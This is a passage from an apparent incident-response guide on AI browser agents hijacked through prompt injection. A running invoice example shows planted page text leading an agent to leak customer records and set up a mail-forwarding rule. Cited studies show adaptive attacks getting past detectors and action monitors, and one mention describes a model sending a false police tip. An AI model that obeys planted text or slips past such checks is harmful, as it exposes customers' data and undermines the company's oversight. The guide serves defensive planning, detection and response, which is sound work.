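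Denying access in this way requires each agent to have its own identity and cryptographic keys. An agent in an employee's browser has neither, so the accounting application cannot distinguish a registered agent from an unregistered one. The company has to look for agents in the browsers' extension lists, among desktop programs and in the vendors' administrator settings. It should start with the agents that are switched on rather than those it has approved, since some are on by default.

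An entry for the agent in the invoice case might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Where it runs | The finance employee's own browser |
| Applications already signed in | Mail, shared files, accounting |
| Other applications within reach | Expenses and personnel records, which the identity provider opens without a new password |
| Most harmful actions | Sending mail, creating forwarding rules, copying customer files, changing payment details |
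| How to stop it | The administrator's switch for the agent, then session revocation at the identity provider and in each application |
| Agent trace | On the vendor's servers for 90 days; two administrators can export it |
| People | Head of finance, on-call security analyst, vendor's emergency line |

The row on harmful actions takes the most work, because someone has to go through each application and list what an employee can do there in a few clicks. It also saves the most time later. An analyst who has this entry would check the mailbox for forwarding rules within minutes, even if the first alert had been about the customer file.

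### Who may switch an agent off

Nelson and colleagues want the incident response policy to state which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment and systems. For browser agents, the policy should name a person and a deputy and specify what each may do without asking for approval.

The on-call analyst should be able to stop a single agent and end one employee's sessions on reasonable suspicion. A mistaken stop interrupts the employee's task and requires some new logins, while in the invoice case the attacker gets more mail every minute the analyst waits. The named person should decide whether to switch off every agent in the company, because that could halt work in several departments.

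In the Coalition for Secure AI's role table, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer does the work and lawyers are consulted. Most companies with browser agents have no model to take offline, so the work falls to whoever administers the browsers and the identity provider. That person needs the rights to do it in advance, because there may be nobody to grant them at night. The plan should not require anyone to reach a lawyer before stopping a single agent.

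Even a well-prepared person can be too slow. For a critical incident, OWASP gives a sample target of starting containment in under 15 minutes. In the invoice case, the customer records left at 09:09. If the alert had arrived at 09:04, the team could have met that target and still lost the records.

Some agent actions have to be stopped automatically. Nelson and colleagues suggest letting security software carry out certain containment actions by itself. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and requiring human approval before it sends data out of the network or deletes important records. The company, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need approval, because an attacker can manipulate the agent into not asking. Automatic stops will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, so it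 is sensible to begin with the few actions that employees rarely delegate, such as creating a rule that forwards mail outside the company.

### Logs that last and contacts that answer

Logs have to last longer than it takes someone to notice a problem. Anthropic found its model's false police tip 72 days after the model sent it. Logs kept for 30 days would have expired six weeks before that, while logs kept for 90 days would have left 18 days to export everything. One case can't set a standard, but it shows that a month is short for an action that causes no visible trouble.

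Longer retention creates privacy and storage problems. OWASP warns that stored prompts can contain confidential or personal information, and agent records can be very large. The Coalition for Secure AI advises setting retention goals when designing a system and then dealing with the storage limits. One compromise is to keep compact records of actions for a year and bulky screenshots for 90 days. Whatever periods the plan sets, those for the agent's trace and the applications' logs should overlap, since an investigator will need to compare them.

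The agent must not be able to alter the evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. If an employee's browser has access to an application's log settings, which is more likely when the employee is an administrator, the agent has that access too. Copying logs to a separate system that the employee's account cannot change solves this problem.

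OWASP recommends recording each emergency contact's name, role, two phone numbers, email address, a secure way to reach them and a backup person. The contact details for the vendor should lead to someone who can stop tasks and preserve data. An address for reporting product flaws isn't enough, because several vendors declined or ignored researchers' reports about hijacks.

The team also needs a way to communicate that does not depend on company systems. OWASP mentions Signal and WhatsApp as options. In the invoice case, the analyst should phone the finance employee to ask about the suspicious forwarding rule, because the rule would forward an emailed question to the attacker.

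### Dividing the work

The Coalition for Secure AI divides responsibility between providers and consumers. Providers, who include model and agent developers, make the model robust, secure the servers it runs on and build in standard safeguards. Consumers control what goes into the model, apply application-level filters, monitor compliance and detect incidents.

The split is a useful start, but it doesn't separately cover the mail service, the file store and the accounting system, where the hijacked agent did its damage. Each should have an application owner, the employee who is responsible for it and deals with its supplier. The split also assigns detection to the consumer, although the vendor may hold the best evidence. Nelson and colleagues point out that a service provider can sometimes spot an attack before its customers do, because it sees events across all of them.

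| Task | Security team | Vendor | Application owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Watches alerts across the company | Warns customers about attacks seen elsewhere | Reports unexplained changes |
| Stopping the agent | Switches it off and ends the identity provider's session | Ends tasks in its own cloud | Ends the application's own sessions and tokens |
| Evidence | Saves browser and network records | Preserves and exports the agent trace | Exports the application's log |
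| Repair | Approves the agent's return | Fixes flaws in the product | Reverses the agent's changes |
| Notification | Gathers the facts for the lawyers | Explains what its systems recorded | Identifies whose data was involved |

The company is still responsible for the whole result, so the security team has to follow up on tasks assigned to others. The team should also know which application owners can end sessions themselves and which have to ask a supplier, because waiting for a supplier's support team could easily take longer than the rest of the containment.

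### Contract terms that matter

An agreement about duties is worth little if the vendor never signed up to its part. Nelson and colleagues say that a contract with a service provider should define its responsibilities, the flow of information and its authority to act for the customer. They also recommend that contracts with suppliers cover the disclosure of incidents, threats and vulnerabilities. For a browser agent, four terms deserve the most attention:

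- The notice period should be a fixed number of hours and should start when the vendor suspects an incident that affects the company. Confirmation can take weeks, and the company may face legal deadlines of its own.
- Log access should cover the whole agent trace, including the content the agent read, in a format that the company can search. The contract should say who may request it and how soon the vendor must deliver.
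- Preservation on request means that the vendor suspends automatic deletion for a named account and period as soon as the company asks, even at a weekend. The two sides can argue later about what the vendor must hand over.
- Help during an incident should include a staffed emergency line, a maximum response time and someone who can confirm which tasks are still running. The vendor should also take part in a rehearsal.

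The plan must also settle whether the vendor may pause the company's agents without permission. If the vendor sees the same planted text hijack agents at another company, pausing its customers' agents immediately may be the fastest way to contain the attack, but it could also interrupt a payroll run. A sensible contract clause lets the vendor pause an agent on strong evidence and requires it to phone the company at once. The contract should also limit what the vendor may tell other customers about the incident.

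A small company may have to accept the vendor's standard terms, but it should still compare them with this list to find the gaps before an incident. If the vendor won't promise access to the trace, the company can export the records itself at regular intervals. If that isn't possible either, it should keep the agent out of applications where the company couldn't investigate misuse.

### Rehearsing the invoice case

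The Coalition for Secure AI recommends discussion exercises every quarter, with a different scenario each time and staff from several departments. OWASP suggests the same frequency for companies of 200 to 2,000 employees. Participants talk through what they would do, which is an easy way to discover, for example, that two managers each think the other has the authority to act. The team also needs a technical drill on real systems, because discussion can't show whether the off switch works.

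The invoice case makes a good drill. The organisers set up a test employee with a mailbox, a file of invented customer records and access to a test copy of the accounting application. They also prepare a harmless mock supplier page, plus an outside web form and email address that the company controls. An agent then searches the mailbox, submits the invented records to the form and creates the forwarding rule.

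The organisers shouldn't rely on planted text to make this happen, because the agent may ignore it and leave nothing to respond to. The drill tests the response, not the model, so they can tell the agent to carry out each step. The trace will then contain their request, so before the investigators see the trace, the organisers should replace that request with the invoice task and add the planted text to the record of the supplier's page.

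The drill's organizers can make it more realistic by declaring the named decision-maker unreachable or starting it on a Friday evening. They should also check whether anyone discusses the incident with the test employee by email.

| Time to measure | Likely cause if it is long |
|---|---|
| First unwanted action to first alert | Nobody monitors the action, or the alert waits in a queue |
| Alert to decision to stop the agent | Unclear authority or an unreachable decision-maker |
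| Decision to the agent's last action | The switch is slow, or a task continues in the cloud |
| Alert to the end of the last usable session | The inventory omits an application, or an owner must ask a supplier |
| Alert to the last forwarded message | Nobody looked for changes that outlast the agent |
| Call to the vendor to confirmed preservation | Wrong contact or no contractual duty |
| Alert to a full list of affected records | Missing logs or logs that are hard to compare |

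The team should treat a session as over only when the application rejects a request from the old browser. An administrator's console may show that a session has ended while an application still accepts requests from that browser.

In the invoice case, the first interval is two hours and 36 minutes, longer than any of the others should be. OWASP also gives sample targets of under four hours to remove the cause of a critical incident and under eight hours to restore service. With the alert at 11:40, the team would have to start containment by 11:55, remove the cause by 15:40 and restore service by 19:40. A company should replace these sample figures with its own after a drill or two. It should repeat the drill when the vendor changes how the agent runs, because a move from the employee's browser to the vendor's cloud changes the switch, as well as which sessions the team has to end.

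## Detecting a hijack

Security software often spots a stolen account by a change in how the employee logs in, such as a new device, a network address in another country, or an application the employee has never opened before. Hijacking a browser agent changes none of these. In the invoice case, the mail service received requests from the finance employee's own computer, over the usual connection, in a session the employee had opened with a valid password and second factor. A cloud browser does connect from a different address, but it also does so during legitimate tasks.

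Access rules are not enough to detect a hijack. Chrome extends an employee's access limits to the agent (Berschadski, 2026, *Future Mode Part 2*), so the agent cannot export data that the employee may not export. But if a finance employee may open a customer file, so may a hijacked agent working in that employee's session. The security team therefore has to look at what the agent reads, what it does and what changes afterwards.

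### Scanning what the agent reads

The earliest possible warning comes from a classifier, a model that checks whether a page contains an injection. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) writes that Chrome runs one on every page its agent sees. The classifier runs while the main model plans the next step, and it blocks actions based on content it flags as malicious. Parker acknowledges that it cannot flag everything.

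In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well such classifiers work. Several of them work at Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser. The team collected injections from pages that a deployed browser agent had read over about a year, added some from an older test set, and paired each attacked page with a copy that lacked the injection. Half of the test pages therefore carry an attack, so readers can calculate the share of attacks caught from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates.

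When prompted to act as a detector, GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of the injections in the pages' HTML code but wrongly flagged 14% of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 4% but caught about 80%. BrowseSafe-Guard, a much smaller detector that the researchers trained, caught 98% and wrongly flagged 1.4%. That result probably overstates how well it would do on other pages, because its training and test pages came from the same collection. An existing classifier or a list of suspicious phrases had flagged most of the injections in that collection, so it contains few attacks that both would miss.

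BrowseSafe-Guard's false-alarm rate also depended on the page's format, rising from 1.4% on HTML to 7.4% on Markdown, a simplified text format. A company should ask its vendor whether the filter scans the same version of the page that the agent reads.

About three quarters of the injections were in ordinary paragraphs, user posts or shared documents, and fewer than 2% were in hidden text. The collection understates hidden text because the researchers kept only injections that also appeared in a screenshot, but a filter that looks only for invisible words would still miss many injections. In about a quarter of the pairs, the injection was in a different language from the page, most often English on a non-English page. An office in Germany could easily check for this mismatch as an extra clue.

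A separate classifier is useful even if it runs on the same model as the agent. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the model had recognised the same injection when researchers simply asked it to look for one.

Classifiers are weakest against text that doesn't read like an instruction. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested planted claims that changed the outcome of a task without replacing the task itself. In one case, a buyer's evidence in a dispute supported a refund of $1,074.99, while the order record authorised $899.99. One content filter fully removed 78% to 85% of the attacks that stated the attacker's goal directly, but only 26% to 34% of those that misstated a fact or the meaning of a figure. The tests used simulated workplaces rather than browsers, but the same problem applies in browsers. If the supplier's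 page in the invoice case had merely listed new bank details, the text would have looked ordinary to a filter.

### Checking each action against the task

An action checker compares what the agent is about to do with what the user asked for, so it can catch an attack even if the text behind it looked harmless. Chrome's checker receives only metadata about the proposed action and no page content. A web page therefore cannot influence it directly, but the checker also has less context.

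If Chrome's checker rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which can hand control back to the user after repeated failures. Parker mentions no alert to the company's security team. A company should ask whether it can receive reports of these rejections, since several in one task would be a good reason to investigate that task.

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tested a checker called DeAction on 2,264 human-labeled actions by computer-using agents. The best version caught 77% of the actions that departed from the user's task, and 90% of its flags were correct. But 44% of the actions in the test were departures, far more than in normal work. The share of legitimate actions it wrongly flagged works out at about 7%, and this is a better guide to normal work because it depends less on how common departures are.

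Some attacks take several steps to succeed. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent assigned to process refunds. A planted note said that an earlier refund had never arrived. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against genuine records, but it accepted the claim and paid $3,612.59 again. The rest of its work was complete. The paper's checker, Path-Aligned Attribution, traces each part of a pending action to the text that supplied or motivated it, and blocks the action if an untrustworthy source has changed something important without justification.

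| Checker | What it judges | Harmful items caught | Legitimate items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Web pages (HTML) | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, prompted | Web pages (HTML) | 97% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, prompted | Web pages (HTML) | 80% | 4% |
| DeAction with GPT-5.1 Thinking | Actions by computer-using agents | 77% | 7% |
| Path-Aligned Attribution with Claude Sonnet 5 | Actions by coding agents | 86% | 6–8% |
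| ARGUS with Claude Sonnet 5 | Actions by coding agents | 44–47% | 16–33% |

The rows come from different tests, so only those for the same kind of item are roughly comparable. The rates are also not per task. *AgentTracer* (2026) reports that its check against the user's intent wrongly flagged 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.5%). Those steps came from 100 tasks, so up to 13% of the tasks could have contained a false flag. *AgentTracer* reduces the problem by attributing a suspicious action to an injection only if it can trace a path from outside content to that action.

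Action checkers also work poorly when the attacker changes a detail of an action the user did request. In tests by Zhang and colleagues at Amazon, two systems that restrict an agent's actions blocked at most 9.7% of the tampered actions, because the task did require a refund or a message. The researchers suggest accepting each important value only from a source with the authority to set it. For a payment, that means checking the account number against the company's own supplier record, whatever the supplier's page shows.

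### Attackers who adapt

The attacks used to produce the table were not tuned to the checkers. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that were. They put pop-ups on mock-ups of ten websites. Each pop-up used everyday wording about an expired session or a security check, and its button led to a fake login page, a permission request or a download. The button's destination was visible only in the page's code. An attacking model then had up to ten rounds to reword and restyle each pop-up, using the defence's output as feedback.

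Three of the detectors raised no alarm even on the original pop-ups. SnapGuard, which examines screenshots, initially cut the attacker's success rate from 89% to 16% against an agent that reads both screenshots and page elements, but the rate rose back to 81% with adapted attacks. DeAction held adapted attacks to a 74% success rate, but it raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages. Across all the defences, adapted attacks succeeded about 92% of the time.

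These figures suggest that a detector that scores well on fixed attacks can do much worse once attackers adapt to it. They are a poor guide to how often a commercial agent would fail, because the agent ran on a small open model that was easy to fool when undefended, and DeAction ran on a substitute model. After the researchers retrained one detector on their attack pages, it stopped all of the original attacks but wrongly flagged 39% to 77% of harmless pop-ups. They don't report testing it against newly adapted attacks.

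Other studies also found that defences do worse against adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the average attack success rate across the tested defences on one small model rose from 22% with fixed attacks to 42% with adaptive ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks got past every detector it evaluated, even in combination, but that detectors still stop some unsophisticated attacks.

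Vendors' own results are more encouraging. Anthropic found that improved safeguards cut an adaptive attacker's success rate against its now superseded Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. A detector is therefore worth running, but a lack of alerts is not evidence that the agent wasn't hijacked.

### What applications, networks and people can report

An attacker can reword a pop-up, but a forwarding rule looks the same in the mail service's log however the attacker persuaded the agent to create it. Application events are therefore useful for detecting careful attackers. The best events to watch are those that employees rarely cause, such as a new rule that forwards mail outside the company or a new public link to an internal file.

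Bulk reading is a noisier signal. An agent may have a good reason to open 80 files, and an alert that counts files would miss the invoice case, where the agent opened a single file containing 1,200 customer records. Counting records would work better if the application logs them. Application events also arrive after the action, and sometimes reach the security team late, so they are more useful for shortening an incident than for preventing one.

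Data-loss prevention software checks outgoing data for confidential material, such as customer numbers or a long list of email addresses in a web form. Berschadski says that Chrome's paid enterprise version inspects agents' data flows in real time, but gives no accuracy figures. Ordinary code can enforce such checks, which is an advantage over asking a model to protect itself. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, while a filter in the application's code prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks.

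That test used secrets that the researchers had planted. Customer data is harder to recognise, especially if the agent rewords it or splits it into small pieces. The software must also inspect web addresses and searches, since Trail of Bits showed that both can carry data out. Chrome restricts model-generated addresses to known public ones, which should prevent some of these leaks. Software on the company's network cannot inspect what a cloud browser sends, because that traffic never crosses the network.

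Security software on the employee's computer is less useful than usual for detecting a hijacked agent. It monitors for new programs, changed files and unusual connections, but a browser agent works inside a browser that is supposed to be running. The software can detect a downloaded program or a new extension, so its alerts are the most useful signal of a hijack through an extension such as BragJack. It would have detected nothing unusual in the invoice case, where the agent only moved data between websites.

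People can notice signs of a hijack that detection rules don't anticipate. An employee may see the agent open an unrelated tab, or a colleague may ask why a shared folder has become public. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends channels for internal reports, user complaints and vendor alerts. Chrome shows the agent's steps in a work log, but an employee who has delegated a task may well not be watching it. Reports and vendor alerts should go to a monitored address, and employees should know that they won't be blamed for false alarms.

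### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts if hijacks are rare. For example, if a company's agents perform 50,000 tasks a day and 5 are hijacked, a detector that catches 95% of hijacked tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise about 500 false alerts a day and about 5 true ones.

- True alerts: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75
- False alerts: 49,995 × 0.01 ≈ 500

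Fewer than one alert in 100 is real. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each, the alerts take about 84 hours of work a day.

Suppose the company requires a second signal, such as an unusual application event, before it alerts anyone. This signal catches 80% of hijacked tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If the two signals err independently, their rates multiply, giving an expected 5 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 3.8 true alerts and 49,995 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 5 false ones.

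| Rule for raising an alert | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 4.75 | 500 | 0.9% |
| Both signals, independent errors | 3.8 | 5 | 43% |
| Both signals, but the second also flags 20% of the detector's false alerts | 3.8 | 100 | 4% |
| Either signal, independent errors | 4.95 | 995 | 0.5% |

The analysts' work falls from 84 hours to about an hour and a half, but the company now misses 1.2 hijacks a day on average instead of 0.25. The third row shows how much the result depends on the signals being independent. Two classifiers that read the same page will often flag the same harmless text, so the second adds little. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that signals based on different mechanisms are also harder for an attacker to evade together than one stronger signal. A page classifier and a mail-service event are therefore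 a better pair than two page classifiers.

False flags may be more common in practice than in the example. BrowseSafe-Guard's 1.4% false-flag rate is per page, and a task may involve ten pages. If the errors were independent, about 13% of harmless tasks would trigger at least one false flag, which is more than 6,000 tasks a day at this company. However, the clean pages in that test were copies of attacked pages, so everyday pages may trigger fewer false flags.

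Chen and colleagues started with about 1.09 million distinct pages from Perplexity's traffic that the agent's classifier or a list of suspicious phrases had flagged. A panel of three models found an injection in only 5.3% of them. This shows how much harmless material broad screening flags, but it doesn't measure the classifier's own accuracy, because the phrase list was deliberately broad.

The ratio of false alerts to real hijacks gets worse as agents get better at resisting attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios against browser agents running the Anthropic model. If stronger models cut the illustrative company's hijacks from five a day to one, the detector alone would still raise 500 false alerts a day.

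Waiting for a second signal also takes time, which the invoice case shows.

| Time | Earliest signal | Why it might not fire |
|---|---|---|
| 09:04 | The classifier flags the supplier's page, or the action checker rejects the mailbox search | The text looks harmless, or the checker accepts a search as part of reconciling an invoice |
| 09:06 | The file store reports a bulk read | The agent opened only one file |
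| 09:09 | Data-loss prevention recognises customer records in a form | The software doesn't inspect the agent's form entries |
| 09:11 | The mail service reports a rule that forwards mail outside the company | Nobody has set up an alert for such rules |

A company that waited for signals from both the classifier and the mail service would get its alert at 09:11, two minutes after the customer records had left. One signal should be enough to pause the agent before a risky step and ask the employee to confirm the step. Calling an analyst should require two signals, unless the event is both rare and serious, such as the forwarding rule.

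### Triage

Triage is the quick sorting of alerts by urgency. The Coalition for Secure AI sorts by severity, by how far the damage could spread, by regulatory exposure and by the effect on customers. An analyst can't judge any of these for a browser agent without a few basic facts, which are best collected in this order:

1. Is harm still going on? A forwarding rule, a public link or a running task makes every later question more urgent.
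2. Was an agent active in that browser or account at the time?
3. What did the employee ask it to do, and does the employee recognise the action in the alert?
4. What had the agent read just before?
5. Which other applications could it reach?
6. Do other employees' agents show the same pattern?

The first two usually require checking a log or an administrator's console, and the third requires a phone call. None requires the full agent trace. The analyst should ask the employee what the task was before describing the suspicious action, because describing it first can influence the answer.

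The team doesn't need to prove a hijack before it acts. It needs only enough suspicion to make waiting the more expensive choice. If p is the probability that the alert is real, acting is worthwhile when

p × (damage avoided by acting now) > (1 − p) × (cost of a mistaken stop).

Suppose, again for illustration, that a mistaken stop costs €50 in lost work and that acting promptly on a real hijack avoids €5,000 in damage. Acting pays off once p exceeds about 1%. For the single detector in the earlier example, p is 0.9%, just below that threshold, and acting on all its alerts would cause about 500 interruptions a day. With two independent signals, p is 43%, so the team should stop the agent first and investigate afterwards.

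In practice nobody will calculate p during an incident, so the plan should list the situations that justify an immediate stop:

- Data or mail is still flowing to an outside address.
- The agent is about to do something that is hard to reverse, such as making a payment.
- The employee doesn't recognise an action that the agent appears to have taken.
- Two signals of different kinds point to the same task.
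- The vendor warns of an active attack, and the company's agent has read the same content.

If a classifier flags a page but the agent does nothing unusual afterwards, the response can wait until someone has read the trace. The flag may only reflect a blocked attempt.

### The alert at 11:40

Suppose the alert in the invoice case comes from the mail service. At 09:11, someone using the finance employee's account created a rule that forwards all incoming mail to an outside address. The request came from the employee's usual computer during a normal session. An analyst who looked only at the login details might conclude that the employee created the rule and close the alert.

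The answer to the first triage question is different here. The rule is still active, so harm may be continuing, and the analyst keeps the alert open. The inventory shows that the employee has a browser agent with mailbox access, and the administrator's console shows a task that began at 09:00. The analyst finishes these checks at 11:44.

The analyst then phones the employee, who says that the agent was reconciling an invoice and denies knowing of any forwarding rule. This account could be untrue, or a thief with a stolen session cookie could have created the rule, but neither possibility is a reason to delay the response.

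At 11:48, the analyst records the incident as level 3 with suspected loss and orders the agent stopped and its sessions revoked. Three of the listed grounds for immediate action may apply, but the fact that mail is still leaving the company would be enough on its own.

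## Stopping the agent and revoking its sessions

At 11:48 in the invoice case, the analyst orders the agent stopped and its sessions revoked, which means ending them before they expire. That can take seven separate actions, and one person rarely has the rights to do them all.

Closing the tab or changing the password may not stop the agent. The agent can be working in a hidden tab or on the vendor's servers, and the browser usually keeps its cookies after a tab is closed. A new password prevents logins with the old one, but an open session relies on its cookie, so the agent may be able to carry on. Some services end their own sessions after a password change, but other applications that the employee opened through the same login may not.

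| Layer | Who can end it | How | How fast | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running task | Employee, agent administrator or vendor | Stop button or administrator's switch | Depends on the product, so measure it in a drill | All sessions, scheduled tasks |
| Browser | Employee or browser administrator | Clear the cookies | Near real time if the computer is online | Copies of the cookies elsewhere |
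| Identity provider session | Identity administrator | "Revoke sessions" (Microsoft), "Reset" sign-in cookies (Google), "Clear user session" (Okta) | Minutes, but up to an hour for Gmail | Sessions that applications started themselves |
| Application session | Application owner, or the identity provider if someone has connected the two | The application's own sign-out command, or a logout message | From seconds to the cookie's full lifetime | Tokens for background access |
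| Access and refresh tokens | Identity administrator, or the program that holds them | Revoke the refresh token | Refresh tokens at once, access tokens in seconds to 90 minutes, occasionally 28 hours | Access tokens until they expire |
| Apps connected to the agent | Administrator of the connected service | Remove the app's access | Depends on the service | Connections through other accounts |
| Cloud browser | Employee or vendor | Stop the task and clear the saved sessions | Depends on the vendor | Sessions in the employee's own browser |

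### The running task and the browser

The analyst is already on the phone with the employee, who can usually stop the task from the agent's window. The administrator should then switch the agent off for that account so that nobody restarts it. Both steps should come before the sign-outs, because an agent that reaches a login page mid-task may prompt the employee to sign in, and an employee who hasn't heard about the incident will probably do so.

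Stopping one task doesn't stop others due to start later. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), teams can set tasks to run on a schedule or after a trigger, and several colleagues can maintain the same task. The administrator should therefore look for scheduled tasks that use the employee's access, including any the hijacked agent created.

The next layer is the browser's stored cookies. Okta, an identity provider, can instruct a company's managed Chrome browsers to delete them, along with cached data. The company chooses which events trigger the deletion, such as suspicious access to an application or an employee clicking "This wasn't me" on an alert. Okta says the deletion happens in near real time but publishes no measurements.

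Okta promotes this feature as a defence against stolen cookies, but it is probably more useful against a hijacked agent. Wiping the employee's browser doesn't remove a thief's separate copy of a cookie. A hijacked agent relies on the cookies in that browser, so one wipe cuts it off from all the applications there, even those that offer no way to end a session from outside.

The wipe leaves the session valid on the application's server, so any copy of the cookie still works. On some company computers, the operating system can then sign the browser in again without a prompt. The wipe may also delete evidence.

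### The identity provider session

In Microsoft's identity provider, Entra ID, an administrator opens the employee's page and selects "Revoke sessions". Entra Diff's *Users Revoke Access* (2026), which compares versions of Microsoft's instructions, shows that Microsoft added these steps in June 2026. Administrators can also run `Revoke-MgUserSignInSession` in a script.

Both methods reset the `signInSessionsValidFromDateTime` field on the user's account to the current time, according to Microsoft. This invalidates the refresh tokens that applications hold for the user and the session cookies in the user's browser. The employee then has to sign in again on every device, even though only one browser was involved. The audit log records the change as "Update StsRefreshTokenValidFrom Timestamp", according to Topedia's *Microsoft Entra*, so the team has an exact time for its incident record.

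In an emergency, Microsoft recommends disabling the account, revoking its refresh tokens, and disabling the user's devices. These steps suit a dismissed employee or a stolen laptop. For a hijacked agent, disabling the devices is usually excessive, and disabling the account can lock the employee out for longer than expected. If an administrator disables an account and soon re-enables it, Microsoft says the re-enabling typically takes 15 minutes to take effect in SharePoint and Teams and 35 to 40 minutes in Exchange. Disabling the account for ten minutes could therefore keep the finance employee out of the mailbox for most of an hour.

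The researcher Fabian Bader found that disabling the account sometimes invalidated access tokens before they expired, according to ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026). Bader measured each case only once. Disabling the account is worth the disruption if the team can't stop the agent or suspects that someone has stolen the employee's credentials.

Microsoft requires a more powerful role to disable an administrator's account than to disable an ordinary employee's. An on-call analyst with only the less powerful role could therefore stop a finance employee's agent but could not disable the account of an IT manager with administrator rights, whose agent can do far more damage.

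In Google Workspace, an administrator opens the user's security page and resets the sign-in cookies. Google's *Manage a user's security settings* says that ending current Gmail sessions can take up to an hour and that the time for other applications varies. In the invoice case, a reset at 11:55 could leave the agent with mailbox access until 12:55.

If a company uses another identity provider to sign in to Google, Google advises ending that provider's session before the reset, because the session may otherwise let the user back in. The same applies to any application that uses a central login.

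It's less clear whether Google's reset covers programs outside the browser. On the security settings page, Google says the reset signs the user out of Workspace applications across all devices and browsers, but elsewhere it warns that the reset does not sign users out of apps such as Gmail and Google Drive for desktop. A company should check this in a drill with the desktop programs running.

Okta's equivalent is "Clear user session". According to Okta's *Universal Logout revocations*, an administrator who uses it ends the session cookies, refresh tokens and access tokens that Okta itself issued. Each application still manages its own cookies and tokens. Veraproof's *Session Revocation Integration* notes that Okta's programming interface revokes the tokens only if the request includes `oauthTokens=true`. An automated response without that setting could end the login session and leave the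 tokens working.

### The application's own session

Microsoft acknowledges that Entra ID cannot directly revoke a session cookie that an application issued. The application might not send the browser back to Entra ID until that cookie expires, so it might not detect a revocation in Entra ID before then.

The slowest of several mechanisms for closing this gap is account synchronisation. If an administrator disables the account in Entra ID, Microsoft's provisioning service, which typically runs every 20 to 40 minutes, can pass the change to connected applications. An application can then end the user's sessions if someone has configured it to. Signing the user out without disabling the account won't trigger this process.

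A faster method is to notify the application directly. Jones and Bradley (2023), in *OpenID Connect Back-Channel Logout 1.0 incorporating errata set 1*, define a logout message that travels from server to server instead of through the employee's browser. OpenID Connect is a widely used standard for central logins. The process works as follows:

1. The application registers a logout address with the identity provider in advance.
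2. The identity provider keeps a record of the applications the user has signed in to.
3. At logout, the identity provider sends each of them a signed message that identifies the user, one particular session, or both.
4. The application checks the signature, finds the matching sessions and ends them.
5. The application replies with a code for success or failure.

Because the message doesn't pass through the browser, it works even when the application isn't open in a tab. But the identity provider can notify an application only if the application has registered an address that the provider can reach. An internal application behind a company firewall may therefore miss the message. If the message identifies only the user, the application should end all of that user's sessions.

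Some access is meant to survive this logout. An application can use the `offline_access` permission to request a refresh token that lets it keep working while the user is away. Jones and Bradley advise that a logout should normally not revoke these tokens. This suits an employee signing out at the end of the day, but after a hijack it could preserve the access the team wants to remove.

Okta offers its own version, Universal Logout. Okta's *Third-party apps that support Universal Logout* lists 16 entries with full support, including Box, Dropbox, Salesforce, Zoom and Google Workspace. The list also includes Slack, but only its Enterprise edition. Support for Microsoft 365 is partial, because Okta can revoke Microsoft 365 refresh tokens but sessions continue until the existing access tokens expire or the user signs out. A company that uses Okta to sign in to Microsoft 365 should therefore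 also run Microsoft's command.

Before any of this can work, an administrator has to enable Universal Logout for each application and, for many of them, enter administrator credentials, as Okta's *Configure Universal Logout for supported apps* explains. During an incident, the analyst must also tick "Also include logout enabled apps and Okta API tokens" before clearing the session, according to instructions from Cerby, one of the supported applications. Otherwise, the Okta session ends but the others stay open.

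### Access and refresh tokens

Tokens present a different problem because programs other than the browser often hold them. OAuth is the standard that lets one application obtain tokens to call another on a user's behalf. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines how an application can cancel its own tokens. The application sends the token to a dedicated address at the service that issued it, and the service checks that the token belongs to that application before cancelling it.

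This isn't much use to a security team, because the standard was designed for applications to cancel their own tokens, and the team usually has neither the token nor the application's credentials. The service also returns the same success code for an invalid token as for one it has just cancelled, so an analyst whose script sends a damaged token could wrongly conclude that the access is gone.

The standard requires services to support cancelling refresh tokens, but only recommends it for access tokens. Many access tokens are self-contained, so an application can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the service that issued them. An application that does this can't detect that a token has been cancelled. ERNW, a German security company, reports that Entra ID issues self-contained access tokens and doesn't support the standard.

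An ordinary Entra ID access token lasts between 60 and 90 minutes, so a token issued at 11:50 could still work 85 minutes after a revocation at 11:55. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes but found that they made applications less reliable without removing the risk.

#### Continuous access evaluation

With Microsoft's continuous access evaluation, Entra ID notifies the application's server of important events, such as an administrator revoking the user's refresh tokens, disabling the account or resetting the password. When the server next receives an access token for that user, it checks for such a notice and can reject the token even if it hasn't expired. The program that sent the token then has to return to Entra ID, which asks the user to sign in again.

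Microsoft warns that a notice can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. ERNW tested the delay in four Microsoft services by sending a request every ten seconds until the service refused it:

| Service | Typical time until it rejected the token |
|---|---|
| SharePoint Online and Teams | 10–40 seconds |
| Exchange Online | Often up to 5 minutes |
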